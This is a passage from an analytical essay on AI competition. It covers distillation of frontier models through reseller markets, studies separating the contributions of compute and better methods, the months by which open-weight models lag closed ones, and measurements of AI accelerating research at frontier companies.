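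Distillation is hard to detect because the same resellers serve many people besides AI laboratories. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a gray market where students, professors, programmers and hobbyists in China buy access to American models, often at 70% to 90% below the official price. The resellers obtain accounts in bulk and sometimes recruit people in poor countries to pass checks that require a real person. Some resellers keep their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers. A developer that buys these records can distill a model without sending it any questions, so the model's owner sees only what looks like ordinary use.

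Governments have done little so far. In April 2026 the White House promised to share information, help companies develop good defensive practices and "explore" ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. Uren was unimpressed, and Anthropic says Alibaba started a new campaign within weeks. In June the US government was preparing to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid conflict with Beijing. Uren thinks penalizing specific companies would deter them better than technical barriers would, but doubts the United States will risk its relations with China to do so.

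Rules against distillation can also affect people who have done nothing deceptive. In *The Distillation Panic*, as summarized by bayesiansapien (2026), Lambert objects to the term "distillation attack" because it groups an ordinary training technique that every laboratory uses with fraud and breach of contract. He worries that this confusion is leading Congress toward measures that would hurt American companies building on Chinese models.

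The most reliable protection is not to sell the model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. The export controls that the US government briefly placed on Mythos and Fable in 2026 probably would have stopped Chinese distillation of both, as Uren observes, but only because they effectively stopped everybody from using them. A company that protects its best model this way gives up the revenue it needs to train the next one, unless the model is worth more to it as a tool for its own research.

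## Measuring what computing power, shared ideas and company secrets contribute

How much a company gains by hiding its methods depends on how much of its progress comes from them. A model can improve because its developer used more compute, because the whole field learned better methods, or because the developer knows something its rivals don't. Researchers have tried to separate these contributions, with conflicting results. A study of 809 models finds that compute explains most of the improvement at the frontier, while Anthropic's chief science officer writes that better methods have dominated.

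### Expressing better methods as compute

Researchers usually express a method's value as the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given result. Amodei calls this factor a "compute multiplier", and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls it the "compute-equivalent gain".

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared models that differ in compute, date and developer, and estimated how much each of these matters. With their estimates filled in, the equation is

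$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = -21.10 + 0.789\,\log_{10}C + \text{period} + \text{company} + \text{model}$$

Here $y$ is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, adjusted so that random guessing earns zero, and $C$ is the model's training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which makes a gain near the top or bottom of the scale comparable with one in the middle. The period term measures how much developers in general had gained since the first period, October 2022 to September 2023. The company term measures how much better a company's models do than small developers' models with the same compute and date. The model term is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain.

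To convert a term into compute, divide it by 0.789 and raise 10 to the result. The last period, July 2024 to March 2025, has a term of 0.692, so its shared methods were worth $10^{0.692/0.789}$, or 7.5 times as much compute. Suppose Meta trained a model with $10^{24}$ operations in the first period, and its model term is zero. The equation predicts these scores:

| Change | Predicted score | Equivalent increase in compute |
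|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | None |
| Ten times the compute | 30% | 10 times |
| Shared methods of the last period | 28% | 7.5 times |
| Microsoft's company term instead of Meta's | 32% | 13 times |
| All three | 67% | 960 times |

The company term measures secrets only indirectly. It covers whatever a company's models have in common after the equation accounts for compute and date, including private data, good engineering and the use of a larger model as a teacher. A company that distilled a rival's model would therefore appear to have a secret of its own.

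### How fast methods have improved

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analyzed hundreds of language models and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction a year, or about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. In a summary with the same title, Epoch AI says that a wide range of values fits the data and that the study leaves out gains from post-training. Developers also tended to adopt better methods and buy more compute at the same time, which makes the effects hard to separate. One critic thinks that correcting for this could cut the estimate about tenfold.

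*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested individual methods instead. On small models, most changes made after the transformer improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so the newest design was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, rather than the 21.7 times expected if they had multiplied. The earlier example of twenty inventions assumed that gains multiply. If those inventions overlapped as much as these did, together they would improve efficiency by a factor of about 12 instead of 38. A rival that lacked one could make up for it with about 13% more compute instead of 20%, which strengthens the case that a single small secret is worth little.

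The large gains appeared only when Gundlach and his colleagues extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. At that scale, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data contributed 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally, the first two changes account for 88% of the gain.

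With only $10^{16}$ operations, the same methods would give a factor of about 20. They would therefore seem to give a factor of 20 to a developer that adopted them while it was small, but 3,360 to one that increased its compute first. The remaining factor of about 170 requires both the methods and the compute, so any division of it between them is a convention.

The total of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate. Fogelson, one of Gundlach's co-authors, has said the team doesn't claim that better data must account for the difference, since they measured loss, not performance on tasks. But data clearly matters. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.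 With $10^{19}$ operations, the newer text was worth a factor of 12.0 and the newer recipes 3.7. The transformer dates from 2017, before the period studied, so these results don't conflict with the large gain Gundlach found for it. The results also don't cover the text that companies keep private.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) measures task performance over a longer period. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so the paper uses models that took more than one test to put all the tests on a single scale. For example, if one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B connect all three. Using this scale, the paper estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

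MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure, but for a different quantity. It finds that the least compute any model had used to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader objected that the result depends on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The reader argued that later models could therefore match these two with much less compute without being much better than the most efficient models of the time.

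| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public text and recipes, small models | 1.9 times, if the two gains multiply |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pre-training methods, extrapolated to large models | 2.1 times |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared methods only, 2023 to early 2025 | About 3.4 times |
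| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks combined | About 6 times |
| MIRI | Cost of matching an existing capability | 16 to 60 times |

The faster methods improve, the more compute a rival needs to make up for being behind. A rival six months behind needs 1.7 times the leader's compute to match it if methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year, and 2.4 times if they become six times as efficient.

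### Compute at the frontier, and a company's own advantage

Mertens and colleagues studied models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them open-weight. Across the whole sample, compute explains 32% of the differences in scores and which company built the model explains 14%, while nearly half remains unexplained. Even within the same company, and after accounting for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

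At the frontier, compute is much more important. The best model in the study's first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. The regression divides the change in log-odds like this:

| Source of the change | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| About 5,000 times more compute | +2.9 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 |
| Company advantage | +0.3 |
| Model term | −1.3 |
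| Total | +2.5 |

(The rows add up to 2.6 because of rounding.) Compute alone more than accounts for the improvement. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company or country is unlikely to stay at the frontier without better access to compute, whatever secrets it has.

Better methods mattered more below the frontier. From early 2023, the compute that major developers needed to score about 15% fell by a factor of 50, with shared methods and company advantages contributing about equally. But the last model in this comparison is Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training what remained on the larger model's outputs. The study counts only the compute for that final training, not the compute used to train the larger model.

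Company terms also varied widely. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, Anthropic 8.7 times, OpenAI 10.5 times and Microsoft about 60 times. This is good evidence that some companies know things others don't, but it is weakest for the companies whose secrets matter most here. Given the standard error of Anthropic's term, its efficiency could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to about 380 times that of small developers. The study included few models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it relied on one outsider's estimates for the weights and training data of 16 models, including large closed ones.

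### Anthropic's contrary account

In his December 2026 post, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Kaplan said outside estimates had typically been too high. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding $10^{26}$ operations.

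Similar mistakes had happened before. Willison (2025) reproduces a correction to an article that had called Claude 3.7 Sonnet a $10^{26}$-operation model. Anthropic told the article's author that the model was smaller than that and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Kaplan's "most" could leave out the largest models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute of leading models from outside, argues that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may well have exceeded $10^{26}$ operations. He had guessed $3 \times 10^{26}$ for the smaller Opus 4 models, but now thinks the real figure may be about a quarter of that. Kaplan also didn't say how much of Anthropic's algorithmic progress came from secrets rather than methods that everyone knows.

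Part of his evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without changing its pre-training loss. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports OpenAI's losses alongside the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
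| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss, but o1 and o3 were more capable. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no figures for the compute those models use while answering. GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training, therefore represents the frontier in their study. They report that when the ten models are included, frontier progress depends less on compute, although compute remains the most important factor.

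### How overestimated compute distorts the result

Suppose a new model performs as well as its predecessor would have if trained with 100 times the compute. Outsiders believe the developer increased compute from $3 \times 10^{25}$ to $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, a factor of 10, so they attribute the other factor of 10 to better methods. On a logarithmic scale, compute and methods each contributed half of the progress. If the new model really used a quarter of the estimated compute, as Nesov now suspects for Opus 4, then compute grew by a factor of 2.5 and methods improved by a factor of 40, which lowers compute's share of the progress from 50% to 20%.

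Errors in estimating compute hide a company's progress only if they grow over time. If outsiders overestimate the compute of every Claude model by a factor of four, they still get the growth in compute right. But they underestimate how efficient Anthropic is compared with other companies, and so how much its secrets contribute. Holding the rest of the regression fixed, its efficiency advantage over small developers would be 35 times, not 8.7.

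Random errors in estimates of compute instead make compute look less important than it is. If outsiders guess too high for some models and too low for others, their estimates predict scores less well, and the estimated effect of compute shrinks.

Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the outsider's estimates and again found that compute was the main source of frontier progress. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2%. But their figure for its compute, $10^{25.8}$ operations, is almost certainly too high. They calculate compute as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, and their figure matches the result of using all 671 billion of V3's weights. V3 is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the weights for each token, about 37 billion in V3. Counting only those gives about $10^{24.5}$ operations, 18 times less.

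This reverses the result for that pair of models. The log-odds of Llama 2's and V3's scores differ by 1.8 (the study's table gives 2.5, which doesn't fit the scores). Mertens and colleagues attribute 1.5 of this to compute. With the lower compute figure and the same slope, compute accounts for about 0.5, or roughly a quarter of the difference. Correcting every mixture-of-experts model would also change the slope, so the exact share is uncertain. Even so, the rerun doesn't show whether compute was the main cause.

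The slope also depends on which models the regression includes. It falls from 0.789 to 0.467 when the regression includes only the larger half of the major developers' models. With the lower slope, the estimated contribution of the last period's shared methods rises from the equivalent of 7.5 times as much compute to 51 times. Either overestimates of the strongest closed models' compute or diminishing returns to compute could explain the lower slope.

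### Other reasons for the disagreement

Some of the conflict may arise because the two claims cover different periods, and each could be right for its own. The regression uses data that end in March 2025, when reinforcement learning had only begun to transform the leading models, while Kaplan was describing progress up to late 2026.

Kaplan's claim is also about the compute that goes into a particular model. Anthropic uses much more compute on experiments, most of which never become products. He calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains the connection with a simple model in which the rate of progress in methods is proportional to

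$$\text{labor}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

Doubling research compute while keeping the same staff then speeds up progress by 37%. An outsider who looks only at the final training run would attribute the result entirely to better methods, even though the developer needed a huge number of chips to find them.

If a method takes enormous experiments to discover but only a modest training run to use, a rival that steals it needs far less computing power than one that has to discover it alone. On Kaplan's account, leaks therefore look more valuable than the regression suggests, and rivals without the chips to run the experiments are less likely to discover the method independently.

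Studies of the same models could also reach different conclusions depending on whether they measure loss or exam scores. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites METR's finding that OpenAI's pre-training loss fell four to ten times faster in 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, but that capabilities did not speed up to match.

Methods that work better with more compute could also inflate an estimate of algorithmic progress. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that is worth a factor of 1.1 with $10^{20}$ operations and 4 with $10^{25}$. A developer that adopted it early and then only bought more compute would seem to keep improving its methods, by about 30% for each tenfold increase in compute. Davidson suspects that the distortion is small at AI companies, because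 they probably compare each new method with one from a few months earlier. Kaplan also has an interest in the answer, since he was criticizing pre-training loss as a basis for limits on AI development. But companies know how much compute they used, so on that narrow question his statement deserves more weight than outside guesses.

### Small steps or large ones

The tests of individual methods only partly support the incremental view, because the many small inventions together contributed much less than the transformer did. Gundlach and his colleagues conclude that progress looks more punctuated than a smooth exponential curve suggests. They also cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

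Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its capability index to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration came mostly from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor, about two, only in late 2025. Many people credit AI coding assistants for that second acceleration, but nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have got the same gain from reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI.

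If so, a large step spread more slowly than the release of DeepSeek-R1 suggests. DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics within four months of o1's announcement, but the richer and more experienced Anthropic may have taken over a year to turn the same idea into faster progress across many tasks. This is one interpretation of two bends in noisy curves, and Anthropic may also have chosen to work on other things first.

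Large steps can also be hard to recognize. In Davidson's example, a laboratory testing the method with $10^{20}$ operations would see a 10% gain and might dismiss it as noise, while one using $10^{25}$ would see a fourfold gain. The incremental argument relies on several teams being close to each invention, but for methods like this one, only teams with enough compute to notice that it works count.

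None of these studies can predict when the next large step will come. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

### When rivals can't see the best solution

Progress can be uneven without large inventions. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) examines 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine data sets, including superconductors, protein structures, Formula 1 racing and 385 AI benchmarks. In all nine, new records came in bursts, separated by long periods without one. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one was likely to take.

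They explain this with a model in which a solution has many components, each with a score between 0 and 1. An innovator can either replace every component at random (a radical attempt) or change one component of the best existing solution (an incremental attempt). If that component scores 0.9, a random replacement has a 10% chance of being better. Once somebody improves it, the search moves on to another component, which may be easier to improve, so one record often leads quickly to more. The number of records after $n$ attempts grows roughly in proportion to $n/\ln n$, compared with $\ln n$ if every attempt is radical. For 1,000 attempts, these formulas give about 145 records, compared with 7 from radical attempts alone.

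Most records in this model are therefore small refinements, which fits the incremental view. But an innovator can refine the best solution only if they can see it. Otherwise, they must improve their own, worse solution or try a larger leap to beat the best one. The model predicts that the record holder's chance of setting a new record falls as $1/\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of attempts so far, while everyone else's falls as $1/n$. Between the hundredth attempt and the ten-thousandth, the holder's chance halves and everyone else's falls a hundredfold.

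Yin and Wang tested these predictions on two kinds of competition. In a series of programming contests, organizers at first showed everyone's solutions immediately, and later hid them for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed ones of the same length. In data-science competitions where solutions stayed private, record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while the rate for other participants fell about as fast as the model predicts.

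These tests count records regardless of size, so 2.3 times as many records may mean much less than 2.3 times as much progress, especially if contestants can copy the leader's program and change one detail. Record holders may also simply be better at the task. Yin and Wang measured how often outsiders set records, not whether their improvements were larger. Applying these tests to AI companies is an analogy, and companies can learn about a rival's best work by hiring its staff or distilling its models.

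Still, the mechanism weakens the argument that secrets will be short-lived if progress comes in small steps. Joliot and Fermi could make the same discovery in 1939 because both started from published work on fission. If the leading AI company keeps twenty refinements secret and each builds on the one before, its rivals don't start from the same place. Even a leaked invention may be useless to them if it improves on another that hasn't leaked.

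## The lag of open models, and AI that speeds up its makers' research

If the leading companies' private refinements build on one another, their rivals should be falling behind, but there is little sign of this among released models so far. The best open-weight models are roughly two to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test, and one long-running estimate of the lag has risen only from three months to four since 2023. But the leading companies also use stronger, unreleased models in their own research.

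### Counting the months

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. The best open model's lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better one.

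Raschka also gives the lag of several well-known models on the day of release. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Ergo. These figures slightly understate how far open models lag, because they leave out the wait for the next release.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. It puts the average lag at four months on its capability index, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months.

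The measured lag also depends on where the count starts, because closed models improve in jumps. In April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. That was above GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released that November). Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind if the count starts at Gemini 3 Pro's release, and more than eight months behind if it starts at GPT-5's.

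Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It bases this on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. METR times how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon.

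| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Index of many benchmarks, best open model on December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Capability index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Hacking and other cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
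| Epoch AI | Checking furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |

Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the British institute's estimate, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the last two. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on the public ones. Epoch AI suspects that this affects its own average, and the longer lags on specialized tests are consistent with that suspicion. If it is right, the general indexes understate the lag.

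### What an average hides

Open models are close to the frontier in some kinds of work and far from it in others. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of work in a computer terminal, half a point below OpenAI's Sol. But on professional knowledge work, experts' ratings put Claude Fable 5 ahead by 92 Elo points, meaning they would prefer its answer about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts hidden in a million-token text, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%.

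Old benchmarks can also make models look more alike than they are. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Its creators design it to separate the models of the day, but developers then improve their scores until nearly every model does well and the benchmark no longer separates them. The analysis distinguishes three eras, early scaling, reasoning and agentic (in which models carry out long tasks by themselves). At the start of each era, one company jumped ahead with a large advance, and the others then worked out what it had done and closed the gap.

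The study tested each era's models on benchmarks from that era, and found that the time open models took to match the era's first closed model halved with each new era. This is good evidence that copying has become faster, but there are only three data points, and the benchmarks were chosen partly by taste. The first closed model of an era is also an easier target than the frontier, because its maker has usually released a better model by the time an open model matches it.

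Cloutier and colleagues also doubt that a model that matches another's score is as good a product. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind on Raschka's index, but they write that nobody used it for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. By contrast, they think the open models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

### Models that outsiders can't test

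All of these estimates compare released models. A company usually has its next model for some time before customers do. DeepMind, for example, had Gopher for a year before publishing anything about it. Nobody outside the companies knows how long the typical wait is now.

There are some signs that early access to a model helps its maker. In September 2026, just after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its coding product Codex, wrote that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while outsiders couldn't use it. He said it had raised his team's productivity so much that some products planned for mid-2027 would be ready that autumn. The newsletter post *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him and points out that OpenAI already had a better model. Within days, the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in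 mathematics, produced by about 10,000 agents running on a model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

Including unreleased models also changes the measured speed of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's progress appears to have sped up by a factor of about 1.7 on an earlier estimate, and 1.9 when the data include more of its internal models. With public models alone, Mowshowitz writes, someone could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the underlying rate hadn't changed.

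### From months to capability

A lag in months doesn't measure how far apart two models are in capability. In June 2026, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index he used, while Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60.

Suppose the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every D months, for open and closed models alike, and the open ones are L months behind. The closed models can then complete tasks that are longer by a factor of

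$$2^{L/D}$$

METR's data long suggested a doubling time of about seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated that figure in November to about 3.6 months for METR's largely software tasks.

| Lag | Leader's task length relative to the follower's, doubling every 7 months | The same, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
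| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 7 months | 2.0 times | 3.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |

If the lag stays at four months, the tasks the leader's best model can handle go from 1.5 to 2.2 times as long as those its followers' models can, because everyone is moving faster. To keep the ratio at 1.5, followers would have to cut their lag to about two months. If a company also keeps each model to itself for three months before release, the lag grows to seven months and the ratio between its best model and the best open one rises to 3.8.

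Even when progress is steady, the gap in hours between leader and follower grows. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months and the follower stays four months behind, a leader that can complete 12-hour tasks is ahead of a follower that can complete tasks of about 8 hours. Seven months later the figures are 24 and 16, so the gap has doubled from four hours to eight. Whether that matters depends on how much useful work consists of tasks between those two lengths.

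Mozilla's own figures, by contrast, suggest that the lag was shrinking, with task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends had continued, open models would have caught up in about 11 months. But METR's newer estimate of the growth rate for the leading public models is slightly faster than Mozilla's for open ones, so the difference in growth rates behind this prediction may already have disappeared.

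### How much research AI now does

So far the leader and the follower have improved at the same rate. The strongest objection to the incremental argument is that being ahead may help the leader improve faster. If a company's best model helps to invent the next one, the company can pull away without a breakthrough, through many small inventions that its AI makes faster than its rivals' AI can.

In 2026 the two leading companies began to publish figures on how AI was speeding up their research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It said people still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up or release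 a system. By mid-August, according to Liberty, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of agents' work for each day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. OpenAI expects research to speed up by less than one might infer from such figures, because many other things can hold it back.

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, Anthropic rated its research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy and found that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led a task if it did most of the work from a general instruction while people only supervised.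 It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none.

To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. A model may be a poor judge of its own contribution. The figures also don't measure how much faster the research went. AI could lead a quarter of the work and still speed up the whole only slightly if the work done by people is the slow part.

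METR's study of Anthropic, carried out over eleven weeks from August to October, tried to measure the speed directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes its findings:

| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| How fast is Anthropic improving its models on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025? | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
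| How much faster has its benchmark index risen since October 2025? | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| What if the data include other developers' models? | 1.4 times |
| How much of the current acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80% |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers reported "signs of life". Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers can't check most of METR's evidence. The 80% figure is the weakest, since METR calls it a guess.

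### When the loop accelerates

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast. Part of a company's progress comes from using more compute for training, and that part hadn't accelerated. If compute had supplied a third of the earlier progress, methods would have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace, and if it had supplied half, three times as fast.

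Better methods require both researchers' labor and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies the staff's labor by about ten. Anthropic's employees have informally reported a multiplier of about twelve.

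This effect is large, but it doesn't imply that progress will keep getting faster, because AI could double the speed of research once without increasing it further. Tom Davidson of Forethought (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the feedback loop into three links: how much research labor a more capable AI supplies, how much that labor adds to total research effort, and how much that effort adds to capability.

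A simple model shows how strong the links have to be. Suppose a company's supply of chips is fixed and AI does all of the research. Each time its methods become twice as efficient, the AI supplies m times as much labor. Research effort rises in proportion to labor to the power a, which is less than 1 because experiments also need chips. Each doubling makes the next one h times as hard. The next doubling then takes

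$$\frac{h}{m^a}$$

times as long as the last. If this ratio is below 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before. If it is above 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

Here are some examples for an a of 0.55, the value in the model of research that Tadepalli used:

| Labor after each doubling | Next doubling 1.3 times as hard | Next doubling 1.6 times as hard |
|---|---|---|
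| 2 times as much | Takes 0.89 times as long | Takes 1.09 times as long |
| 4 times as much | Takes 0.61 times as long | Takes 0.75 times as long |

In the last case, if one doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 9, 7 and 5 months. If labor only doubles each time, they take 13, 14 and 16. The table's values of m and h are invented, and nobody has good measurements of either at a frontier company. Yudkowsky thought it would be an unlikely coincidence for self-improvement to settle at a steady pace. He is right in this model, because the pace is steady only if h exactly equals m to the power a. But if the ratio of those two quantities were slightly below or above 1, the pace would still look steady for years.

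After reading METR's report, Davidson thought the first link was much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability had produced a lot of extra labor. He raised his estimates of the other two links only a little and concluded that the loop still might or might not accelerate. He added that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even if it didn't accelerate further.

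### Experiments, chips and judgment

The most obvious limit is compute. A thousand AI researchers can propose ideas quickly, but they need chips to test those ideas, and some tests take weeks. Economists have suggested that progress will hardly speed up if labor grows but the supply of chips doesn't. Davidson thinks Anthropic's acceleration rules this out, because labor grew much faster there and compute didn't, but he finds it plausible that chips will become the limit later. Progress would also slow if many of the best methods worked only at ever larger scales, because a company with a fixed supply of chips couldn't reach them.

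Tadepalli disputes the facts behind this. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more chips. He calculates that if Anthropic did that, AI caused less than half of the acceleration rather than 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but that doesn't rule out faster growth in the chips used for experiments. Tadepalli inferred the increase from the company's incentives, so the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. If Tadepalli is right, Davidson has less reason to think that research can speed up without more chips.

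AI is also better at some parts of research than others. It is harder to train a model to choose a promising research direction than to write code, because it can take months to find out whether the choice was good. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If AI does everything except choose the direction, the pace of research depends on people's judgment.

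These limits may not be close. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis.

### Whether the leaders are pulling away

A feedback loop gives one company a lasting lead only if its rivals don't get the same benefit. Liberty writes that the key question is whether a private lead "compounds faster than it diffuses". Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement was similarly mainly about how fast improvements leak.

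The lag of open models gives a rough test of METR's estimate. Suppose open developers were three months behind in October 2025, as in Epoch AI's earlier estimate, and continued at the old rate while Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in one year, as METR's estimate implies. By October 2026 they would have been seven and a half months behind. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was only two months behind when it came out in November, and three months behind in December.

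The simplest explanation is that open developers sped up too. They can distill the leaders' models and pay to use them as programmers and research assistants. Large American rivals also pay to use them. Liberty cites a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. If that explanation is right, releasing a model gives everyone else much of the research speedup that its makers get from it.

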